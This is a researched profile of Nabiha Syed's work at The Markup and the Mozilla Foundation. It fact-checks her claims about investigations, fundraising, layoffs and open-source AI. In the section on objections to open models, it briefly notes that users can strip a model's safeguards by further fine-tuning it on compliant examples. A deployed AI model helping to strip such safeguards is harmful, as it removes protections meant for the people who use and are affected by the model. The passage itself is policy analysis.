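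The reporters also found the pixel inside the password-protected portals of seven health systems. For this they relied partly on Pixel Hunt, a project with Mozilla in which volunteers installed a browser add-on that shared their pixel data with The Markup. The project captured data about real patients on five of the seven systems. One patient's portal sent Facebook the patient's name, their doctor's name and the time of an appointment.

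Privacy specialists thought some hospitals had probably broken the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law that restricts how hospitals share patient information. Houston Methodist disagreed, arguing that someone who clicks a booking button may not complete the appointment or may be booking for a relative. Meta said it filtered out sensitive health data before storing it in its advertising systems. The reporters could not determine whether Meta had done so in these cases, or whether it had used the data for advertising.

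The most direct result was that some hospitals removed the pixel before publication. By 15 June, Froedtert Hospital in Wisconsin and six others had taken it off their booking pages, and at least five of the seven health systems had removed it from their portals. Houston Methodist removed it too, days after defending it. The 100 hospitals came from a ranked list, not a random sample, so the study can't show what share of all American hospitals had the problem.

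### Internet prices by neighbourhood

Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin's investigation that October used the search tools on internet companies' websites, where a customer enters an address and sees the plans available there. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) explains how the newsroom automated those searches for AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. The reporters sampled 10 percent of the addresses they had collected in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded the cheapest plan on offer.

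The reporters looked for places where a company charged everyone the same price for very different speeds. AT&T's basic plan cost $55 a month whether it delivered less than 1 megabit per second or 300. The reporters called any offer below 25 megabits per second a "worst deal" and compared who received them within each city. They counted a gap of at least five percentage points between groups as a disparity.

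| Comparison within each city | Cities tested | Cities with a disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income and higher-income areas | 38 | 92% |
| Areas with the fewest and the most white residents | 32 | 66% |
| Areas that 1930s lending maps rated worst and best | 22 | 100% |

In Oklahoma City, which had the widest income gap, AT&T offered slow service to 53 percent of addresses in lower-income areas and 7 percent in upper-income ones.

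AT&T had told regulators that such differences reflected cost, population density and low demand, so the reporters ran a statistical model that adjusted for density, competition and the share of households that already had broadband. The income gap still met their threshold in 26 of 38 cities, but the racial gap did so in only 10 of 32. The Markup wrote that disadvantaged areas still got the worst offers more often "in the vast majority of cities", which is too strong for race by the study's own threshold. But the adjustment may have removed too much of the gap. People are less likely to subscribe when the only plan on offer is slow and overpriced, so low take-up can be a result of the disparity as well as a cause.

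The study used the speeds the companies advertised and did not test the connections. The Markup also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Its staff belonged to a union whose parent represents telecom workers, and AT&T had argued that the parent union would gain from more broadband construction.

### Did Los Angeles ban the practice?

In a 2026 interview Syed said that the investigation covered more than a million offers in 45 cities and that Los Angeles became the first city to ban such pricing. The reporters did collect 1,151,430 offers from 45 cities, but they based their findings about neighbourhoods on 848,618 offers in 38 cities, after dropping places where a company's speeds hardly varied or the sample was too small.

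Her account of Los Angeles is more generous. On 24 January 2024 the city council voted 13–0 for a motion by Councilmember Marqueece Harris-Dawson. The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024) describes the motion as a ban. But KFI AM 640's *LA City Council Moves to Improve Internet Access Equity* (2024) reports that it sought to update city law so that officials could investigate complaints of digital discrimination. The motion directed the city's civil rights department to educate residents, track complaints and set up a way to forward them to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator. Techdirt's *Los Angeles Passes Rule Banning Broadband Deployment Discrimination* (2024) also describes a vote to create new rules.

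Los Angeles seems to have been the first city to take up the issue. Community Networks' *LA Leads Way In Push To Leverage FCC's New Digital Discrimination Rules* says so, and The Markup attributes the claim to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns for local broadband. But the motion set no rule on prices, and the city had not yet defined "digital discrimination". In September 2025, LA Civil Rights (2025), the department responsible, announced nearly $230,000 in penalties over the previous year for discrimination in commerce, education, employment and housing. It did not list internet service as a separate category.

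The Markup also shares the credit with local campaigners. Digital Equity LA, a coalition of 70 nonprofits, cited The Markup's study in its letter to the council, along with a California Community Foundation report on Charter, the city's dominant cable company. Yin and Sankin had left Charter out of their study because all its offers were fast.

### Money, staff and editors

Syed says in her DirectWomen résumé that she took The Markup from zero to 30 employees and raised $32 million. The Markup had 28 employees when it was sold, so 30 is about right for the end of her time there. The starting figure of zero is harder to defend, because the announcement of her appointment already named ten staff besides her, Angwin and a managing editor, though most of the journalists among them had resigned that spring and come back.

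The $32 million fundraising figure needs a similar adjustment. Nieman Lab reported that $23 million was raised for the launch, most of it from Newmark, who had pledged his share before Syed arrived. It is unclear from the résumé whether the $32 million is the organisation's lifetime total, which would mean only about $9 million of it was new, or the amount Syed raised herself, which would bring the total to about $55 million.

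She also says that she successfully negotiated the staff's labour contract. The NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, represented the employees by October 2022.

The Markup changed editors twice in 2022. In April Angwin became editor-at-large and Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, took over the newsroom as interim editor, Talking Biz News reported. In August The Markup appointed Sisi Wei after a search that Syed led with the board. Angwin left in February 2023. The hospital story appeared under Adler and the internet study under Wei, although work on the pixel had begun while Angwin was editor.

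### Congress and the class actions

The Markup's biography of Syed says that under her leadership Congress referred to the publication's work 21 times and that the work "inspired dozens of class action lawsuits". Her résumé says The Markup's work "spurred almost a dozen Congressional hearings". A reference in Congress doesn't show that the work led to a hearing, since a member can mention an article at a hearing that would have happened anyway. Neither document lists the references or the hearings.

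Some of The Markup's influence on Congress is easy to confirm. In November 2022 it reported that tax-filing services including H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer were sending customers' financial information to Meta. Within weeks Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers wrote to the companies about it. H&R Block customers also sued Meta in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group of people.

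The hospital story led to a suit even faster, when an anonymous patient sued Meta in California the day after it appeared. POZ, a health magazine, reports that the complaint identified at least 664 hospital systems or medical providers whose websites had sent patient data to Facebook. With that many potential defendants, it is plausible that dozens of suits followed. It is less certain that The Markup inspired all of them, because patients had sued over hospital trackers before it existed. A court dismissed a 2016 case against Facebook and several health organisations, and a Massachusetts hospital group agreed in January 2022 to pay $18.4 million to settle another, without admitting wrongdoing.

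The reporters and their editors deserve the credit for what these investigations found. Syed kept the newsroom funded and staffed so that a team could spend months on one dataset. Her legal experience may also have helped, since large-scale scraping can raise legal questions, but her advice on particular stories isn't public.

### Awards and boards

Fast Company put The Markup on its 2022 list of most innovative companies. Syed lists this among her own honours, although the magazine gave it to the organisation. In 2023 she received the Digital Civil Rights Award from the civil rights organisation NAACP and from Archewell, Prince Harry and Meghan's foundation. The business publication Crain's named her to its "40 Under 40" list the same year.

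She also joined the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, the newspaper she says she represented over the Snowden stories. She sat on the boards of the New York Civil Liberties Union and The New Press, a nonprofit publisher, and advised Ex/Ante, a $30 million venture fund focused on privacy and cybersecurity.

### The sale to CalMatters

In April 2024 CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics and policy, acquired The Markup, which then had $5 million in philanthropic funding. Wei became CalMatters' chief impact officer. Syed became a strategic adviser and left in June, shortly before she started at Mozilla.

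The Markup kept its name and still publishes with CalMatters, including new stories in the Pixel Hunt series. One joint investigation showed how code on websites could make it harder for Californians to have their personal data removed. The Markup reports that much of that code has since disappeared.

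## What has she done at the Mozilla Foundation, and what does she say about AI?

The Mozilla Foundation announced Syed's appointment as executive director on 15 May 2024, and she started on 1 July. According to Mozilla Foundation (2024), she would lead more than 100 full-time employees and manage a budget of $30 million a year. She took over from Mark Surman, who had run the Foundation for 15 years and stayed on as its president.

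Surman wanted her to begin with what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI. In his announcement for the Mozilla Foundation, he asked her to work with other public interest groups to "shift the narrative on AI", to fund open datasets, tools and research, and to build a global community of people working on responsible technology. She also took charge of fundraising and all the Foundation's advocacy programmes, and within four months she had closed the advocacy division.

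### Who owns Firefox

When Syed arrived, the Foundation directly owned Mozilla Corporation, the company that makes Firefox. In June 2026 a new nonprofit called Mozilla.org took over the Corporation, the other Mozilla companies and the trademarks. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the change, confirms the date. The new body sets long-term strategy, invests the money and pays the Foundation an annual grant, and Mozilla compares it to an endowment. The Foundation keeps ultimate control because it appoints most of Mozilla.org's board.

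Syed runs the Foundation's grants, fellowships and public programmes, but not Firefox. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo is chief executive of the Corporation and Surman is president of Mozilla as a whole, according to Mozilla's leadership page.

### The cuts of October 2024

On 30 October 2024 Syed told staff by email that the Foundation was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions. Mozilla said the cuts affected about 30 percent of the team but gave no headcount. TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* estimated the number at about 36 people. The global programmes division had run the fellowships, the awards and the annual Mozilla Festival, according to It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down*.

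Syed wrote that a "topsy-turvy, distracting time requires laser focus", and that this sometimes meant giving up excellent work because "it won't get us to the next peak". Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* quotes her next line, "Lofty goals demand hard choices." In these passages she explains why she wanted fewer programmes, but doesn't say why she picked these two divisions or mention a shortage of money.

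The cuts drew criticism because campaigning for an open internet was a large part of what people expected from Mozilla. SiliconANGLE's 2024 article was headlined *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter*. Cpt.Jank's *Mozilla Rebrands, Reaffirms its Mission To Protect Open Web* described speculation that Mozilla was giving up advocacy for a more commercial focus.

Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's head of communications, replied that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was revisiting its approach. He gave the statement directly to several outlets, including Silicon Republic for its article *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024). Quinn reported in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts* that Syed had told staff the Foundation would stop taking part in advocacy entirely. But in the words he quotes from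 her email, Syed said only that the two divisions were "no longer a part of our structure".

### Did advocacy survive?

Much of the global programmes division's work continued. The Foundation held its festival in 2025 and 2026, and Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten fellowships. In September 2026 the Foundation put up posters around New York that criticised Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk by name and contrasted them with little-known technologists from the fellowship. Ziyaad Bhorat, a Mozilla vice president, said the aim was to "poke a hole in the mythology" about how innovation happens, according to The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026). The posters are a form of advocacy and fit Surman's request to change the public conversation.

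There is less evidence of the Foundation campaigning for particular laws or changes in company policy. In December 2026 Mozilla advertised for someone to write AI policy papers and represent it before regulators, but Jobmeerkat's *AI Policy Manager* (2026) places the job in Mozilla's global public policy team. Mozilla already had a separate head of public policy when Syed arrived, so this team probably didn't replace the division she closed.

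Surman also called the Foundation the "movement building arm" in 2024, while Mozilla now calls it the project's "philanthropic grantmaker". Borrman's reply is convincing if advocacy means arguing in public and funding people who do the same, but less convincing if it means organised campaigning, which was the closed division's main job.

### The rebrand and the Barcelona festivals

Syed decided within a few months that the Foundation needed a new look. People often mistook it for the Corporation, according to Pentagram, the design firm she hired. SiliconANGLE made this mistake in its report on the cuts, calling the Foundation the developer of Firefox.

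She asked for a design that "evoked textiles", which weave many strands together and vary between cultures. The design, released in 2025, uses bright colours, hand-scribbled elements and shapes that designers can rearrange, but keeps the Corporation's typeface. In Creative Boom's *Nabiha Syed on how Mozilla Foundation's rebrand signals a spirit*, she calls the mood "defiant optimism". She was also rewriting the Foundation's strategy at the time. New projects included an online magazine, *Nothing Personal*, and a series of artists' assemblies on AI, both mentioned in the notes to Computer Says Maybe's *Unlearning in the AI Era w/ Nabiha Syed at Mozilla Foundation*.

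The Foundation presented its new data platform and the first teams in its incubator at the fifteenth Mozilla Festival, held in Barcelona in November 2025. The festival returned to the city from 28 to 30 October 2026 with the theme "Wilding", according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2026*. In 2024, Syed wrote about trying to "rewild" the internet beyond the big platforms.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sent four people to the 2026 festival. Collings, York and colleagues (2026) praised the panels and workshops in *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What I learned at MozFest 2026* getting more from conversations in the corridors than from the sessions. These friendly accounts by participants are good evidence that the festival still attracts the digital rights movement, but not that it changes much outside that movement.

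### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective is a website where communities can share or sell datasets for building AI. It grew out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record speech in about 300 languages. Some contributors had begun to ask who benefited when AI companies trained on open recordings. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some still wanted fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment.

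The uploader keeps ownership of the dataset, fills in a datasheet that explains its intended uses, and chooses the terms. A community can let anyone use its data, require credit, allow only research or education, limit access to certain regions or charge a fee. It can also require that it approve each download request. The uploader receives the full price of a paid dataset, and the downloader pays 5 percent on top. Staff review every organisation and dataset, and they reject copyrighted material that the uploader lacks the rights to, even if the uploader claims fair use.

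The platform had over 300 datasets when it launched in November 2025. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets on it, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. On 19 May 2026, the Foundation turned the platform into a separate British company whose governing rules bind it to its social mission. The Foundation had committed up to $10 million to it and had already paid half (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). E.M. Lewis-Jong, who used to direct Common Voice, runs the company.

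The selling side has developed more slowly than the launch suggested. The Mozilla Foundation announced in *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) that communities "can sell their datasets". But in May 2026 it was still promising to introduce payments "soon", and in June SiliconANGLE described the compensation system as forthcoming. That September, Syed said the company was committed to "fair market value" for creators, but she did not say how much any of them had earned.

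Enforcing the terms will also be difficult. Someone who downloads a dataset for research can train a commercial model on it. The Foundation's listed safeguards include watermarks, legal action, and tags that identify the downloader. These could help a community trace a leak or sue over it, but they can't get the data back.

### The incubator and the Studio

In November 2025 the Foundation also launched an incubator for technology that has a working prototype but no secure funding. The first four projects included MethaneMapper, an American tool that uses satellite data to find harmful gases, and an Argentine one that lets people without technical training test language models for bias. Teams must work in the open and share their data and what they learn.

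The next round is about AI and democracy. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) sets out a $1 million budget, with $50,000 for each of ten projects and another $250,000 each for two of them later. In *Democracy x AI Cohort*, the Foundation argues that AI can still strengthen democratic life, but only if alternative technologies get support early enough to survive.

Syed judges the projects by "product-community fit". Start-ups usually look for product-market fit, which means making something that enough customers will pay for. She wants founders to also ask whether the product serves the people they set out to help. She accepts that this costs revenue in the short term. She is betting that as software becomes easier to build, users' trust will protect a company from competitors better than its technology can. The first teams joined only a year ago, too recently to test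 this.

By November 2026 the Foundation was hiring a vice president for a new Studio, at $284,000 to $431,000 a year. According to Jobmeerkat's *VP, Mozilla Studio* (2026), the Studio is meant to turn promising public-interest prototypes into tools that people adopt and that can cover their own costs, a purpose described in much the same terms as the incubator's. The vice president will take over an existing portfolio and decide which projects to extend or stop.

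In that listing, the head of the Studio reports to "the CEO", and the Foundation was also advertising for a chief of staff to the CEO. In late November, Mozilla's leadership page still gave Syed's title as executive director, which is the title Mozilla has confirmed. Both jobs involve the Foundation's own strategy and money, so "the CEO" most likely means Syed, either because the wording is loose or because her title was about to change.

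### AI without a few large companies

Syed gave her fullest account of her views on AI in September 2026, in a podcast interview with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social entrepreneurs. Her main concern is who gets to build the technology. She said young people hear that the innovators are Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that everyone else will use what these few people make. She wants young people to reject that idea before they discuss any particular product. She made the same argument in her 2024 essay, but there she named Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk.

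Her alternative is what she calls human-scale AI, "small, local, open, connected models" that communities use to build what they need. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. A clinic or a school could adapt such a model to one task without sending its records to an outside company, and no supplier could later withdraw it or raise the price. Syed said that using ChatGPT for everything is "like using a crane to pick up a pencil". She plans to make human-scale AI the theme of the incubator's next cohort.

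She compares this with Firefox, which gave people an alternative to the web browsers Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. The comparison is not exact, because Mozilla built Firefox itself, while communities usually use open models trained by companies such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump* (February 2025) credited DeepSeek with bringing new attention to open-source AI. A community can keep using a DeepSeek model indefinitely, but it depends on DeepSeek or a rival company for a better one.

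Syed also values openness because outsiders can audit an open system and help correct it. How much they can audit depends on what the developer releases. With the weights alone, researchers can test and modify a model, but they usually need the training data to find out where a bias came from. The Data Collective's datasheets could help with that.

### Objections to open models

The most serious objection is that a developer can't take back an open model. A company that discovers a danger in a chatbot it hosts can change it for every user at once or switch it off. Openness makes faults easier to find, but once people have downloaded the weights, a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and the old copies keep working. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies with requests it would normally refuse.

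Syed said that when people don't yet understand a technology, one option is to "watch it closely". Privacy makes that harder when a model runs on someone's own computer, because there is no central record of what they do with it. Outsiders can study the model itself, but they can't see how people use it.

She didn't answer these objections in the interview, and the host, Hala Hanna, didn't raise them. Mozilla's leaders set a goal in 2023 of showing that open-source AI can be trustworthy, but that doesn't answer the objections either. Her preference for small models suggests a partial answer, because a model that can't do much harm is not much more dangerous without its safeguards. This is a better defence of human-scale AI than of releasing the most capable models, and Syed didn't distinguish between the two.

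The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months, and models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop are further behind. The crane comparison is a fair reply for tasks such as transcribing a local language or sorting public records. But if the most valuable work needs the most capable models, the companies that own those models will keep much of the power Syed objects to.

In the interview, Syed mocked the pressure to adopt AI, joking about the sales pitch that anyone who avoids it will lose their job "and all of society will end". She didn't discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

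### Toasters and regulation

Syed's model for regulation is product safety. Early toasters could explode in people's faces, she said, but the law came to require testing, so people can now plug one in without worrying. Similarly, she said, years of research on car injuries led to seat belts and child seats. In her view, people with several jobs can't be expected to investigate every product they use, so products have to be safe by default.

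Here she combines safety rules, which require a manufacturer to test a product before selling it, with liability, which lets an injured person sue afterwards. Either could apply to a company that sells a chatbot. Both are harder to apply to open models, because one company may train the model, a stranger may modify it and a local group may use it. Syed doesn't say which of them should be responsible if the model hurts someone.

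She also tells governments not to panic about being "behind" industry. She says they should decide what they want and learn how the technology works from people who don't profit from it. She would rather they wait than pass bad laws on technology they don't yet understand. She suggests that people who want to put pressure on governments start small. For example, a parent whose child's school is introducing an AI curriculum can ask who the partner is and where the children's data will go.

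### Should children have AI companions?

When Hanna asked what nobody should build, Syed named products that replace human attachment. Social media companies designed features such as endless scrolling to capture attention, she said, and chatbots that offer friendship or romance now threaten attachment, which is more basic. Children learn from real friends how to disagree, be wrong and apologise. She said preteens in particular should not be allowed to use such chatbots, because the consequences are enormous and "we don't even fully understand them yet".

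Moments later she criticised "we don't know, so we should ban it" as a common fallacy in policy debates. This seems to contradict her earlier argument, as she had just given the lack of understanding as part of her reason for keeping children away from companions.

The two positions can be reconciled. Hanna had asked whether the decision should depend on foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent or concentration of power, and Syed answered, "I think it's all of them." On those criteria, companions for preteens are an unusually strong case for a ban. A child can't give meaningful consent, and harm to how a child learns to form relationships may be hard to undo. A tool that helps adults sort public records has neither problem, so it makes sense to allow it and watch what happens. Syed doesn't spell out this reasoning, but it is the most natural reading of what she said.

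It still depends on the harm being likely as well as serious, and she cited no evidence for that. Supporters of companions could argue that some lonely or isolated children benefit from them. She also didn't define a companion, set an exact age limit or say whether the law, the companies or parents should enforce it. A law could require companies to check their chatbot users' ages. It would be much harder to enforce against a companion running on a family's own computer, using the kind of small, local model Syed wants more people to adopt.
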